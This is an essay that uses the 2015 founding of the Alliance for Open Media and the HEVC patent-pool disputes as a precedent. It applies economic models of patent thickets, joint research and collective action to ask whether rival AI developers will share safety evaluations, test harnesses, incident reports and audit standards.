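# What the founding of AOMedia suggests about rival AI labs sharing safety infrastructure

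## The question and the concepts needed to judge it

Shared safety infrastructure means the tools, tests, warning channels and standards that multiple AI developers use to find and limit the dangers of their models. These developers are rivals that sell similar products to the same customers, and each can build most of its safety tools alone. Digital video offers a precedent for rivals pooling their work. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Netflix and three other technology companies founded the Alliance for Open Media (AOMedia) in 2015 as a consortium that develops video formats and other media standards under a royalty-free patent policy, according to AOMedia's *Welcome to the Alliance for Open Media*.

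The question is whether rival AI developers will share a particular piece of safety infrastructure, such as a program that checks whether an AI model can break into computer networks, and on what terms. A company could publish the program, give it to a few competitors under a contract, or hand it to a neutral body that runs it on everyone's models. The terms settle who may use it, what users pay or promise in return, who may change it later, and what happens to a company that free rides by using what others have built without contributing to it. AOMedia's members had to settle the same points for video, and understanding their answers requires knowing what a video format does and how patents attach to it.

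### Codecs, standards and patents

A codec is a method for compressing video and playing it back, or the software or chip that carries out that method. Phones use one to record video. An hour of uncompressed 4K video, at 8.3 million pixels a frame, three bytes a pixel and 30 frames a second, would fill about 2.7 terabytes, far more than most phones hold. The widely used codec H.264 typically reduces this to about 45 gigabytes, and its successor HEVC to about 22.5. Both save space by exploiting repetition. The encoder compares each part of a picture with the parts around it and with neighbouring frames, and where they are similar, as with a background wall, it stores a short description instead of the pixels. A decoder in the phone or television playing the video uses those descriptions to rebuild the picture.

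The decoder can do this only if it follows the same rules as the encoder. If a grandmother's television has no decoder for the format that the phone recorded in, the video of the party will not play. So every device and service along the way must share at least one codec. Manufacturers also build many decoders into chips, which nobody can redesign after the sale. A streaming service that supports several formats has to prepare and store a copy of each film in each format. The industry's usual answer is a standard, a published technical description that any manufacturer can follow. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and related rights, regards competitors' joint work on standards as a success story. Once compatibility is settled, buyers can choose between televisions by price, design or extra features.

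WIPO also sees friction here, because a standard succeeds through wide adoption while the patent system rewards inventors. The friction is sharpest with standard-essential patents, which anyone following a technical standard has to use. WIPO's *Standard Essential Patents* includes Wi-Fi, USB, 4G and H.264 among its examples. A kettle maker can usually get round a competitor's patent on a handle by designing a different handle, but a laptop maker cannot get round a patent on a step that the Wi-Fi standard requires, because a laptop that skipped the step would not connect to the router.

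The owner of such a patent could block the whole standard by refusing a licence or demanding an unreasonably high fee, WIPO warns, and companies have a commercial reason to push their own patented methods into a standard. Many standard-setting bodies therefore ask participants to disclose relevant patents while the standard is still being developed, and to promise in advance to license them on certain conditions. The bodies generally stay out of licence negotiations and disputes over whether a patent is valid.

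A single standard can involve many patents, which belong to many owners and apply in many countries. A patent pool reduces the paperwork by letting several owners license their patents together through one administrator. A television manufacturer can deal with a pool much as a café pays a collecting society for the recorded songs it plays, instead of writing to every songwriter. Typically, members may use one another's patents, outsiders can buy a standard licence to the whole bundle, and the members divide the fees by an agreed formula. Patent owners do not have to join, so a manufacturer that has paid one pool may still owe money to owners outside it, or to a second pool for the same standard.

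The promises that patent owners make to standard-setting bodies come in two main forms. FRAND, which some bodies call RAND, is a promise to license on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, normally for a fee. Manufacturers of 4G phones pay patent owners on this basis. The promise doesn't set a price. A company that sells ten million phones a year would owe $1 million at ten cents a phone and $20 million at two dollars, and a patent owner might defend either rate as reasonable. WIPO notes that owners and manufacturers also argue over whether a patent is valid and whether it is essential to the standard, and that some of these arguments end in court. Small companies have the most difficulty with this system, which *FRAND licensing for SMEs* (Manthey, 2026) describes as complex and favoring those with resources.

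Royalty-free means that the patent owners who signed the licence charge no fee. WIPO describes FRAND promises as more common, but the main web standards are royalty-free, so a programmer can write a browser that displays ordinary web pages without paying the companies that helped draft those standards. A royalty-free promise removes the argument about price, at least among the owners who made it, but an owner who never signed can still ask for money later.

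### What AI developers do for safety, and what they could share

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is an industry-supported non-profit, founded in 2023, through which leading developers share safety practices and threat information. For membership purposes, the FMF's *Our mission* defines a general-purpose model as "frontier" if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A model can therefore qualify without being the best in the world, and the threshold rises as more capable models reach 12 months of wide use.

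Much of what these companies do for safety starts with a safety evaluation, a test of whether a model can do, or tends to do, something dangerous. Tendencies are harder to test than abilities, just as a driving examiner can more easily find out whether a learner can park and brake than whether the same person speeds on an empty road at night. The FMF uses the term "frontier capability assessments" for procedures that test whether a model has abilities such as helping someone to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, mounting advanced cyberattacks, or acting autonomously in certain advanced ways.

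If an evaluation turns up a dangerous ability, the developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, add filters that catch dangerous questions and answers, restrict who gets access, or hold the model back. After release, its staff watch for misuse and for new ways around the safeguards. Developers have begun to promise outside checks as well. In September 2026, six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed a voluntary accord with the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Duball (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*) says it centres on internal controls and independent audits. Stan (2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire the outside auditors by 31 December.

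Developers could share four different parts of this work: test harnesses, test content, threat and incident information, and standards for testing and audit.

A test harness is software that runs evaluations on a model. It gives the model a task, supplies any tools the task allows (often a sealed-off computer on which the model can run programs), stops it after a set time or number of attempts, scores the outcome and keeps a log. The tasks themselves are separate from the harness. A model that gets one attempt and no tools may fail a task that it would solve with ten attempts and a web browser, so two developers who report results on the same tasks may not have measured the same thing. Using a common harness would fix that and would reveal little, since a harness need not contain dangerous knowledge or information about how a company built its model.

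Test content consists of the questions and tasks in a test, together with the answers and marking guides. It is much riskier to share. If a model saw the questions during training, its score no longer shows what it can do. Some content is also dangerous in itself. A good test of whether a model can help with a biological weapon needs questions that only a specialist would think to ask, and correct answers to mark against, and an attacker might learn from both. Test content can also reveal to competitors which abilities a company expects its next model to have.

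Threat and incident information consists of warnings about likely attacks and details of failures, attacks and near misses that have already happened. Shopkeepers on the same street share it when one of them takes a forged banknote and telephones the others. AI developers might share a phrase that gets past a model's safeguards, or signs that a criminal group has opened accounts with several companies. Speed matters a great deal because a warning is of little use to companies that have already been attacked. Reporting an incident is also risky, because the company admits a weakness to competitors, and perhaps to customers and lawyers, and because a careless report can teach the attack to people who had not thought of it.

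Standards for testing and audit are rules about which evaluations a developer should run, when to run them, how well a model must do, and who is qualified to check the work. Restaurant hygiene ratings depend on similar rules. A top rating is informative only because inspectors judge every kitchen by the same list. Publishing a standard is easier than getting companies to agree to it, because it can impose costs and delays on every company that follows it, and a demanding one may suit large companies better than small ones. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch a self-regulatory body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

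A single safety problem can involve all four. Suppose a developer worries that its model could help an amateur grow a dangerous virus. It might publish the harness that runs its virus test, keep the questions secret, warn two competitors in confidence when a user gets past its safeguards, and argue in public that every developer should have to run such a test before release. The company could truthfully answer yes or no if asked whether it shares its safety work, so a forecast has to specify what would be shared.

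### Why the video comparison is tempting, and why it is doubtful

AOMedia's *Members* lists Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft on its steering committee, and Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* has listed all four as members. The Forum's home page, however, names only Google and Microsoft of the four, along with Anthropic and OpenAI. These four firms compete for customers in several markets, and they have already shown that they can write a technical standard together.

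Safety infrastructure also looks similar to a video codec. Few people choose a streaming service for its codec or a chatbot for the software that ran its safety tests. Both are background technology that each company would otherwise have to develop on its own, duplicating work and producing results that do not match. The companies that founded the FMF had something like this in mind. In their joint announcement, which appears in Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, they promised work on technical evaluations and benchmarks and a public library of solutions.

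Another concern is single-vendor control, in which one company decides how a technology that others depend on will change. A video service would not want to rely on a format whose owner also runs a competing video service and could alter the format or its price. An AI developer would have similar reason to worry if a competitor owned the test that regulators and customers treat as decisive, because the competitor could revise the test to suit its own models. Joint ownership is an obvious remedy in both cases.

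The doubt is about who benefits. A company that develops a better codec saves money itself. If a streaming service can send an hour of film in 22.5 gigabytes instead of 45, it stores and transmits half as much data, and it can compare the saving with what it spent on engineers. Compatibility adds to the benefit, because a format becomes more useful to each company as more devices can play it.

Safety work mostly protects people outside the company that does it. If an evaluation reveals that a model could help someone make a weapon, and the developer fixes the model, most of the people spared harm are strangers who may never have used the product. The developer pays for the test and the delay. It also benefits, because a disaster could bring lawsuits, lost customers and stricter laws, possibly for its competitors as well. But preventing a catastrophe doesn't reduce any bill the company already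 pays, and a company can often test whether its own model is dangerous without a competitor's help.

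## Finding the motive: why seven companies founded AOMedia

Amazon, Cisco, Google, Intel, Microsoft, Mozilla and Netflix announced AOMedia on 1 September 2015. Prices and the founders' statements mostly support the usual explanation, which is that the companies wanted to escape HEVC because its patent licences had become expensive and nobody could predict how much further the prices would rise. But the companies had started talking long before the release of the price list that supposedly provoked them, and Google already had a free codec that the other six could have adopted.

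### What HEVC would have cost

A company that wanted to use H.264 dealt mainly with one patent pool, run by the licensing administrator MPEG LA. Under the terms that Via LA now publishes for that pool, a manufacturer pays nothing on its first 100,000 devices each year, 20 cents on each additional device up to five million, and 10 cents on each one above that. From 2011 to 2015, no company had to pay more than $6.5 million a year. A subscription streaming service with more than a million subscribers owed even less, at most $100,000 a year, according to Streaming Media's *HEVC Advance*.

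Organisations that earned much of their income from patents disliked this cheap model, according to Ars Technica's *Microsoft, Google, Amazon, others, aim for royalty-free video codecs* (2015), and HEVC gave them a chance to ask for more. MPEG LA kept its HEVC price low, at 20 cents a device after the first 100,000, and charged nothing for streaming. It did raise the annual limit on royalties to $25 million, as Via LA's *Decoder-Encoder Sublicenses* confirms. Then, on 26 March 2015, HEVC Advance (2015) announced a second pool, which it expected to include the patents of GE, Technicolor, Dolby, Philips and Mitsubishi Electric. The trade magazine Streaming Media believed that GE was behind the new pool and wanted more for its patents than it thought MPEG LA's pool would pay.

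HEVC Advance published its first price list on 21 July. The royalties were 80 cents for a phone, $1.10 for a set-top box or games console and $1.50 for a television, according to Streaming Media Blog's *New Patent Pool Wants 0.5% Of Every Content Owner/Distributor's Gross Revenue* (2015). There was no free allowance or annual limit, and companies would have to pay for products they had already sold. Streaming services and broadcasters would also owe 0.5% of the revenue they earned from HEVC video, including advertising revenue. Buyers could not yet check which patents they would be paying for, because HEVC Advance (2015) was still inviting patent owners to submit them, and its outside evaluator would not begin accepting submissions until 1 August.

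Even paying both pools would not have covered all the HEVC patents. According to Streaming Media's *With HEVC Royalty Payments Getting Steep, it's Thor to the Rescue*, Sony, Panasonic, Qualcomm, Nokia and Broadcom all had extensive HEVC patents and belonged to neither pool, and some of them were rumoured to be forming a third. AOMedia launched 42 days after the price list came out.

The table below shows the annual bill for a company that sells 50 million phones in developed countries. It also includes the lower prices that HEVC Advance had adopted by 2018.

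| Licence | Fee per phone | Annual limit on device fees | Fee on subscription streaming | Bill for 50 million phones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.264, MPEG LA, 2015 | 20 cents, then 10 cents above 5 million | $6.5 million | At most $100,000 a year | $5.48 million |
| HEVC, MPEG LA, 2015 | 20 cents | $25 million | None | $9.98 million |
| HEVC, HEVC Advance, July 2015 | 80 cents | None | 0.5% of revenue from HEVC video | $40 million |
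| HEVC, HEVC Advance, March 2018 | 40 cents | $40 million, of which at most $30 million for mobile devices | None | $20 million |

In the summer of 2015, adding HEVC to those phones would have cost nearly $50 million a year, nine times what the company already paid for H.264. A phone maker could probably have afforded that. Streaming Media calculated that 80 cents would add about a quarter of one per cent to the cost of an iPhone 6. Manufacturers had also paid far more in the past. *The internet needs a competitive, royalty-free video codec* (2017), by Google employees Bankoski, Frost and Grange, says that the pool for MPEG-2, an older codec, initially charged $4 for a device that could only play video and $6 for one that could also record it.

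A streaming service's royalty would depend on how much of its video was in HEVC. Streaming Media calculated that if a tenth of Netflix's video had been in HEVC in 2014, when its revenue was $5.5 billion, it would have owed 0.5% of $550 million, or $2.75 million. With all its video in HEVC, it would have owed $27.5 million, compared with $100,000 for H.264. Streaming Media Blog warned that companies like Netflix and Facebook would pay over $100 million a year. That was an exaggeration, at least for the near future, since a service would need $20 billion of HEVC revenue to owe that much. But the royalty had no cap, so it would have grown with the service.

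HEVC Advance cut its July prices on 18 December. Its *Updated royalty rates designed to continue widespread industry adoption* (2015) announced lower device fees, annual limits and no charge for video that viewers watch free. Streaming Media's *HEVC Advance Releases Revised Licensing Terms* explains that the new terms also dropped the royalty based on a percentage of revenue. A subscription service would instead pay half a cent per subscriber per month at first, up to $2.5 million a year. If all of Netflix's 57.5 million subscribers had counted, the fee would have come to $3.45 million, so Netflix would have paid the maximum.

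In March 2018 HEVC Advance dropped its streaming fees and set a single annual limit of $40 million (HEVC Advance 2018). HEVC Advance's *Royalty Rate Structure for Trademark Licensees In-Compliance* (2018) lists a royalty of 40 cents per phone, half the original rate. A company making 50 million phones a year would still have owed the two pools about $30 million. According to Streaming Media's *The State of Streaming Codecs 2026*, the same administrator, by then called Access Advance, brought streaming fees back in January 2025 with a video distribution pool that covers both AV1 and HEVC.

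### What the founders said, and what they stood to gain

Cisco gave the most detailed reasons in *World, Meet Thor*, three weeks before the launch. It complained that HEVC cost up to sixteen times as much per unit as H.264, with no annual limit, and that many patent owners were in neither pool. Cisco could absorb such a fee on its expensive video-conferencing rooms, but not on its conferencing programs, WebEx and Spark, because it offered free versions of both. A call also works best if everyone in it has the same codec, so Cisco would have gained little by giving HEVC only to paying customers.

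Browser makers had the same difficulty on a larger scale. Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all give their browsers away, and HEVC Advance wanted a fee for decoders in browsers and operating systems. At 80 cents a copy, the lowest rate on the July list, a browser with 100 million new users would have cost its maker $80 million in fees. In *Forging an Alliance for Royalty-Free Video*, Mozilla objected on principle, arguing that people had built the web by inventing things without asking permission and that patent licences get in the way.

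Mozilla also had a practical reason, which better explains why it wanted partners. Building a codec that is safe to give away means reading a great many patents and deciding which ones the design might infringe. The work is expensive, and a company that shares its conclusions with a competitor may have them used against it in court. AOMedia let its members divide the legal work without that fear. Cisco had been paying lawyers and consultants to do the same work for its own codec.

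Microsoft's spokesman, Ian LeGrow, talked mainly about uncertainty. MPEG, the group that writes standards such as H.264 and HEVC, finishes the technical design before companies find out which patents they need and what the owners will charge. CNET's *Tech giants join forces to hasten high-quality online video* quotes LeGrow as saying, "For a big company, there is uncertainty about the cost of supporting a technology." With a royalty-free licence agreed in advance, Microsoft could put a codec into Windows or the Xbox without worrying about later royalty demands.

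Google's spokesman, Matthew Frost, complained that a new standard every ten years was too slow for what people now did with video. Google owned YouTube, the largest streaming service in the world, but had little say in the standards YouTube depended on.

Intel expected the alliance to bring "higher quality with lower delivery costs". As a chip maker, it could sell better processors if people had better video to watch on them. It could also lose money by backing the wrong codec. Bankoski and colleagues point out that putting a decoder on a chip is a waste of time and money if it goes unused because hardly any video exists in that format or the licence is in doubt.

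The motives of Netflix and Amazon are harder to judge. Executives from the other five founders supplied statements for the launch announcement of the Alliance for Open Media (2015), but nobody from Netflix or Amazon did. Netflix had already used HEVC for *House of Cards*, so it had something to lose by switching codecs. In BlogGeek.me's *The beginning of the end of HEVC/H.265 video codec*, Tsahi Levent-Levi guessed that the fee on streaming revenue was the deciding factor. That's reasonable, but another of Streaming Media's analyses found that a subscription service like Netflix would save more on bandwidth by using HEVC than it would pay in royalties, so the size of the fee alone would not have ruled HEVC out.

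In its later explanations, Netflix doesn't emphasize fees. In December 2025 it wrote that it had seen early on how a modern, open codec would benefit both the company and the wider industry. Netflix engineer Liwei Guo says in the Alliance for Open Media's *AV1 at Netflix* that the main reason for using AV1 is efficient compression. Both statements are a company's accounts of its own success, given many years later, so they are weak evidence of its motives in 2015. There is even less evidence of Amazon's motives. It ran a streaming service, sold devices and rented out video-encoding software, so it could have faced fees in several parts of its business.

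### Why Google's free codecs had not settled the matter

Google had tried to solve the problem alone. It bought the codec company On2 and released two free codecs, VP8 in 2010 and VP9 in 2013. YouTube delivered more than 25 billion hours of VP9 video in 2014. If the other founders had wanted only to avoid royalties, they could have adopted VP9 and saved themselves years of engineering.

Most of the companies held back from VP9 because it belonged to Google. According to CNET, Cisco wanted a royalty-free codec for its conferencing products but not one that Google alone controlled, and Microsoft shunned VP9. CIO's *Cisco's Thor project swings a hammer at Web video codecs* describes a similar reluctance among browser makers to support a competitor's technology, along with worries about the licence. Chip makers also had reason to hold back, because they cannot redesign a decoder after selling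 it and, as Bankoski and colleagues concede, a single company's specification appears less stable than a standard.

Cisco even called VP9 "proprietary", though anyone could read, use and modify its code. When readers objected, Cisco replied in *The Four Dimensions of Open* that free code was not enough. It also wanted a standards body, rather than any single company, to control changes. One reader had already pointed out that Cisco had also written the first version of its own codec alone. That was fair, although Cisco did then hand the codec to others.

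A few years earlier, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, had tried to choose one codec that every browser should support for video calls. Google backed VP8 and Cisco backed H.264. After a long argument, the IETF required both. VP9 also had a technical weakness. In *Netflix Discusses VP9-Related Development Efforts*, David Ronca, who ran encoding technology at Netflix, told Streaming Media that his data showed it was less efficient than HEVC, though still very good.

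Bankoski and colleagues would dispute that VP9 had failed. They write that by late 2017 billions of devices could play it, including nearly all 4K smart televisions. All three worked on Google's codecs, but YouTube's size makes VP9's spread easy to believe. Much of that spread, however, came after AOMedia's founding. In the summer of 2015, Google's own services used VP9 heavily, but several of the companies Google most needed would not accept it.

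Those companies could not expect much help from the existing standards bodies. The group that began designing H.264 in 2001 wanted a simple version that anyone could use without paying. Most of the patent owners agreed, but several refused, which defeated the plan. MPEG tried again in 2011 and received three proposals, including VP8, but six years later Bankoski and colleagues could not point to any published result that was royalty-free. Microsoft had also published its own codec, VC-1, through another standards body, but MPEG LA set up a patent pool and collected royalties on it.

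By 2015, three groups were therefore working on free codecs. Mozilla was developing Daala with Xiph.org, a non-profit that makes free media formats. The engineers were trying methods that older codecs had not used, partly to avoid existing patents. Cisco announced its codec, Thor, on 11 August. Google was working on VP10, the successor to VP9. Mozilla had also helped form NETVC, an IETF working group meant to produce one royalty-free standard, and both Mozilla and Cisco had brought their codecs to it. Google had not submitted VP9, though engineers from Mozilla and Cisco said publicly that they would welcome it.

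Each company had something the others lacked. Google had the most mature technology and the largest audience, Cisco had experienced codec engineers and a procedure for checking patents, and Mozilla had new methods and a reputation for independence. Streaming Media's *Amazon, Google, and More Working on Royalty-Free Codec* reports Frost as saying that the companies eventually saw no sense in three free codecs competing. They agreed to merge the three, and Google planned to contribute everything it had developed for VP10 instead of releasing that codec separately.

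### Was it really about royalties?

The founders began discussions about 18 months before the launch, according to Frost, which puts the start in early 2014. That was a year before anyone announced a second HEVC pool, so HEVC Advance cannot have given the companies the idea. Forty-two days would also have been a very short time in which to agree on a consortium and merge three codecs. The second pool probably strengthened the case for an existing plan, and perhaps brought in companies that were still hesitating. Wikipedia's *Alliance for Open Media* similarly credits HEVC Advance with increasing support for the alliance.

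Uncertainty seems to have mattered more than price. After December 2015 a device maker knew the most it could owe HEVC Advance, and by 2018 the price of a phone licence had halved. If the founders had objected only to the price, the case for an expensive new codec should have weakened. But the total cost of HEVC was becoming harder to work out. Technicolor left HEVC Advance to negotiate its own licences. A third pool, Velos Media, formed around the patents of Ericsson, Panasonic, Qualcomm, Sharp and Sony, and was still refusing to publish its rates in 2018, according to Streaming Media's *HEVC Advance Cuts Content Fees on Streaming*. Over the same period AOMedia grew from seven members to thirty.

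Some people in the industry thought AOMedia was a bluff. The talk at IBC, a broadcasting trade fair held shortly after the launch, was that the founders only wanted to frighten HEVC Advance into lowering its prices, according to Streaming Media's *HEVC's Journey in 2015*. Two bankers who specialised in patents, Elvir Causevic and Ed Fish, also suggested that AOMedia might be meant to start a negotiation. The timing gives this view some support, because HEVC Advance promised to adjust its fees on 24 September, just over three weeks after the launch.

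Peter Moller, HEVC Advance's chief executive, told Streaming Media that it made the cuts because some substantial companies in the alliance were refusing to adopt HEVC, not because of the alliance's proposed codec. Moller had an obvious reason to play down a rival codec, but his answer is plausible. Large customers can put pressure on a seller by not buying, and some of the pressure came from outside AOMedia. Joe Inzerillo, the technology chief of Major League Baseball's streaming company, had called the fee on gross revenue a "nonstarter". So the founders did gain bargaining power, but they kept developing their codec after they had used that power. AOMedia released AV1 on 28 March 2018, fifteen days after HEVC Advance gave up its streaming fees.

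A more serious alternative comes from the economics of complements, which are products that people use together, like printers and ink. When ink gets cheaper, people print more, and a company that sells printers benefits. Better and cheaper video compression is a complement to a Netflix subscription, an Intel processor and a YouTube advertisement, so all three companies had a reason to invest in it even if nobody had charged them a royalty. Bankoski and colleagues argue that the cost of storing and transmitting video was enough to make Google, Cisco and Mozilla put more than 100 engineers to work on free codecs. Netflix's results with AV1 also fit this explanation, since its subscribers watched 5% more 4K video and noticeable drops in picture quality became 38% less frequent.

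The order in which companies joined fits this explanation well. The chip designers AMD, Arm and Nvidia joined in April 2016, and the software company Adobe and several video specialists followed within months. Facebook was a member by the time AV1 came out. Apple, the most conspicuous absentee in 2015, joined in January 2018. Levent-Levi had thought it unlikely to switch, because it owned HEVC patents and its devices already contained HEVC decoders. It joined without giving up HEVC, which it had recently added to its own streaming system. Samsung joined in 2019, and Alliance for Open Media's *AOMedia's Adoption Showcase Spotlights AV1 as the Future of Video* lists both it and Apple among the members with board seats. By 2018 AOMedia's own documents were describing Apple, Arm, Facebook, IBM and Nvidia as "founding members", which can mislead because the title refers to rank, not to who was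 there in 2015.

Some companies joined AOMedia even though they owned video patents. Multichannel News' *Next-Gen Video Alliance Challenges Widely-Used Streaming Technology* reports that Cisco, Microsoft, Apple and Samsung all held patents in MPEG LA's pool. Broadcom held HEVC patents that were in neither pool. All five sold products that use video, and presumably stood to gain more from those products than from video royalties.

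The companies most interested in royalties did not join AOMedia. Its thirty members in late 2017 included none of the five companies that HEVC Advance expected as its first licensors, and none of the five in Velos. The most telling comparison is between Broadcom, which joined, and Qualcomm, which did not. Both design chips and had HEVC patents, but Qualcomm also earns a great deal from licensing. Leonardo Chiariglione, MPEG's founder, complained that patent owners had grown more aggressive and that many had no interest in making products with MPEG's standards, according to BlogGeek.me's *AV1 Specification Released*. Such owners lose income if a codec is free, and they have no products that would sell better because of it.

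This pattern doesn't show which motive was strongest. A company that sells products with video in them would want lower royalties, more bargaining power and better compression, while a company that earns its money from licences would want none of these. The cases of Apple and Samsung help only slightly more. By the time they joined, the two pools with published prices could together charge a device maker at most $65 million a year, a small sum for companies of that size. Apple and Samsung probably cared more about the video that YouTube and Netflix were going to send to their phones.

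These motives don't explain why the founders needed a consortium, because companies that wanted cheap video, more bargaining power with patent owners and no royalties could have got much of each by adopting VP9. The remaining explanation is that they didn't want to depend on Google. A Cisco employee wrote after the 2015 launch that AOMedia would bring Google's codecs closer to being a true standard by giving other companies a place to add their technology and check the patents. Google still had a lot of influence. Adrian Grange, one of its engineers, chaired the group that developed AV1, and Streaming Media described the new codec as largely built on VP10. But Google could no longer change the codec by itself, and that was enough for Microsoft and Cisco to support it.

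Google gave up sole control of its codec because the codec was worth more to the company if Microsoft's browser and other companies' chips could play it, not because Google feared dependence. If competitors distrust a safety test that one AI developer controls, that developer might likewise hand the test to a joint body to get it accepted. An AI equivalent of the pressure from HEVC's patent owners is much harder to find, because no outside group charges AI developers rising, unpredictable fees for the right to test their own models.

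## Weighing the payoff: when a firm gains by pooling work with rivals

AI developers have no fees like HEVC's to escape, so they need some other gain from pooling safety work. The obvious one is saved engineering effort. A company must weigh that gain against what it gives up, and it gives up much less by sharing testing software than by sharing a report of its own failure.

A simple sum sets the gains against the losses. A company comes out ahead by sharing when:

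S + F + R > K + A + L

On the left, S is the development cost the company saves by sharing the work, F is any outside fee or penalty it avoids, and R is its share of the wider benefit. For a codec, R might be extra subscriptions from sharper pictures. For a safety measure, R is the part of the averted harm that would have fallen on the company. On the right, K is the burden of coordinating with other companies, including meetings, lawyers and compromises over design. A is the lead over rivals that the company gives up, and L is its exposure to legal and disclosure risks, such as a lawsuit or a leak.

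The table applies the sum to four cases. All the figures are invented, in millions of dollars, for one company.

| Invented case | S | F | R | K | A | L | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codec | 30 | 50 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 | +75 |
| Test harness | 8 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | +6 |
| Incident report | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 10 | −11 |
| Incident report, under a law that penalises silence and protects reporters | 1 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | +5 |

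Even if nobody charged the $50 million royalty fee, the company would still gain $25 million by sharing the codec. That is consistent with AOMedia's continued growth after HEVC's published prices fell. The gain from sharing the harness is smaller. If a design dispute added $7 million in legal and management time, the company would do better to build its own.

The incident report prevents $200 million of harm, but nearly all of that harm would have fallen on strangers. The company receives 1% of the benefit, or $2 million, while reporting costs it $13 million, so it loses $11 million. To break even, it would have to receive 6.5% of the benefit.

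Now suppose a law fines companies $16 million for not reporting, with an even chance that regulators find out, so the expected cost of staying silent is $8 million. The law also protects companies that report, reducing their exposure from $10 million to $2 million. The company now gains $5 million by reporting. With only the penalty or only the protection, it would still lose $3 million.

### Why royalties pile up

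The avoided fee is the largest figure in the codec case. Antoine Augustin Cournot showed in 1838 why fees owed to several owners grow so large. His example was brass, an alloy of copper and zinc. If one company has a monopoly on copper and another on zinc, each sets its price without considering that a higher price reduces the other's sales. Brass then costs more than it would if one company sold both metals, and the two monopolists together earn less than that one company would. *Navigating the Patent Thicket* (Shapiro, 2001) applies this reasoning to products that need licences from many patent owners.

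Suppose phone makers would take 100 million codec licences if they were free, and one million fewer for every cent on the price. A single patent owner would charge 50 cents and collect $25 million. Two owners acting separately would each charge about 33 cents. Phone makers would then pay 67 cents and take only 33 million licences, and the owners would collect $22 million between them. With four owners, the price would be 80 cents and the total income $16 million. Shapiro shows that N owners pricing separately produce a combined markup N times the monopoly level if buyers' sensitivity to price stays the same. In this example, buyers become more sensitive as the price climbs, so the total price rises more slowly.

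One pool charging a single price would cure this, but HEVC's patents were never all in one pool.

Shapiro was more worried about a related problem called hold-up. A chip maker that knows about a patent early can often design around it cheaply. If the patent appears after production has started, its owner can threaten to stop sales and demand far more than the invention is worth. Shapiro thought companies could do little about this without patent reform. AOMedia's legal reviews could make such surprises less likely, but no search finds every patent, and pending ones are especially hard to find.

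The remedies have drawbacks too, which count under K and L. Patent owners have to agree on a price and on how to divide the income, and competition authorities become suspicious whenever rivals set fees together. Avoiding a $50 million royalty can justify a lot of coordination. But for a safety test, F is zero unless a government, an insurer or a court penalizes firms for going without it.

### What joint research does to the amount of research

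In *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988) found that saving duplicated work can increase total research rather than reduce it. Their model has two companies that first choose how much research to do and then compete in selling the same product. Research lowers a company's production costs and, because ideas leak, also lowers its rival's costs by a fraction β of that saving. This fraction is called the spillover.

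If the companies choose their research separately, each does this amount:

x = M(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

If they choose it jointly but still compete for customers, each does this amount:

x = M(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

M is the gap between the most any buyer would pay and the unit cost before research. The price falls by b for each extra unit on the market, and γ determines how quickly research becomes more expensive. The two amounts are equal when β is one half. Cooperation increases research above that value and reduces it below.

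With M = 100, b = 1, γ = 2 and a spillover of 0.8, companies working separately do 17.5 units of research each, while partners do 31.3 each. A company working alone holds back because most of its effort helps a competitor, while partners count both companies' savings. If the spillover is 0.2 instead, separate companies do 26.3 units each and partners do 15.9, because cooperation lets them stop racing to undercut each other. Partners never earn less than they would have separately, since they can always choose the same amounts of research, so companies may cooperate without a subsidy.

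The size of the spillover depends on the kind of work. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990), in a correction to their paper, suggest that general, early-stage research spills over more than specific product development. A test harness is general work, so developers who pool it might get better harnesses as well as cheaper ones. A secret method that makes one company's model unusually reliable is closer to product development. If rivals agreed on a joint budget for such methods, they might spend less on them than if they competed.

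Companies can usually pool some of their work and keep the rest private. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* models two rivals that do joint and private research in parallel. In the model, the joint share is between 20% and 80% of the total and rises with spillovers.

All the benefits in the 1988 model come from cheaper production, so private incentives can be enough. The model fits a codec, which reduces a streaming company's bills, but it fits a harness only to the extent that the harness saves engineering time.

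### Why pay for something that will be free?

Anyone can use AV1 without paying AOMedia's members, whether or not they helped develop it. In the hypothetical codec example, a company that let others do the work could have gained the full $90 million benefit without the $15 million cost. Joining therefore makes financial sense only if the company's contribution affects whether the codec appears or how well it suits that company.

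*The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) gives the standard account of when someone will pay for a shared good that others can use for free. Each member of a group would prefer the others to pay, but one member may have so much at stake that it would gain even if it paid the whole bill. Suppose a shared harness costs $20 million and is worth $100 million to all developers together. A developer that gets 30% of the benefit, or $30 million, would build the harness alone. One that gets 5%, or $5 million, wouldn't, and it doesn't need to once the larger developer has built it. Olson calls this tendency the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

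The larger company will also stop spending too early. It receives 30 cents of every dollar of benefit, so it will add a feature only if the feature is worth at least $3.33 to the group for each dollar spent. The group as a whole would be better off if the company kept spending until an extra dollar produced only a dollar of benefit for the group.

Google's part in AOMedia only partly fits this account. Google had funded free codecs on its own because YouTube stood to gain from better compression, but it could not make its rivals willing to use them by spending money.

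Olson is most pessimistic about large groups, in which nobody notices whether one more member contributes. There are too few frontier developers for that to happen. If one of six companies stopped contributing to a joint testing project, the other five would notice at once and might stop too. Fear of that can keep a company contributing even when it would prefer to free ride, though Olson shows that groups of this size may or may not sustain cooperation.

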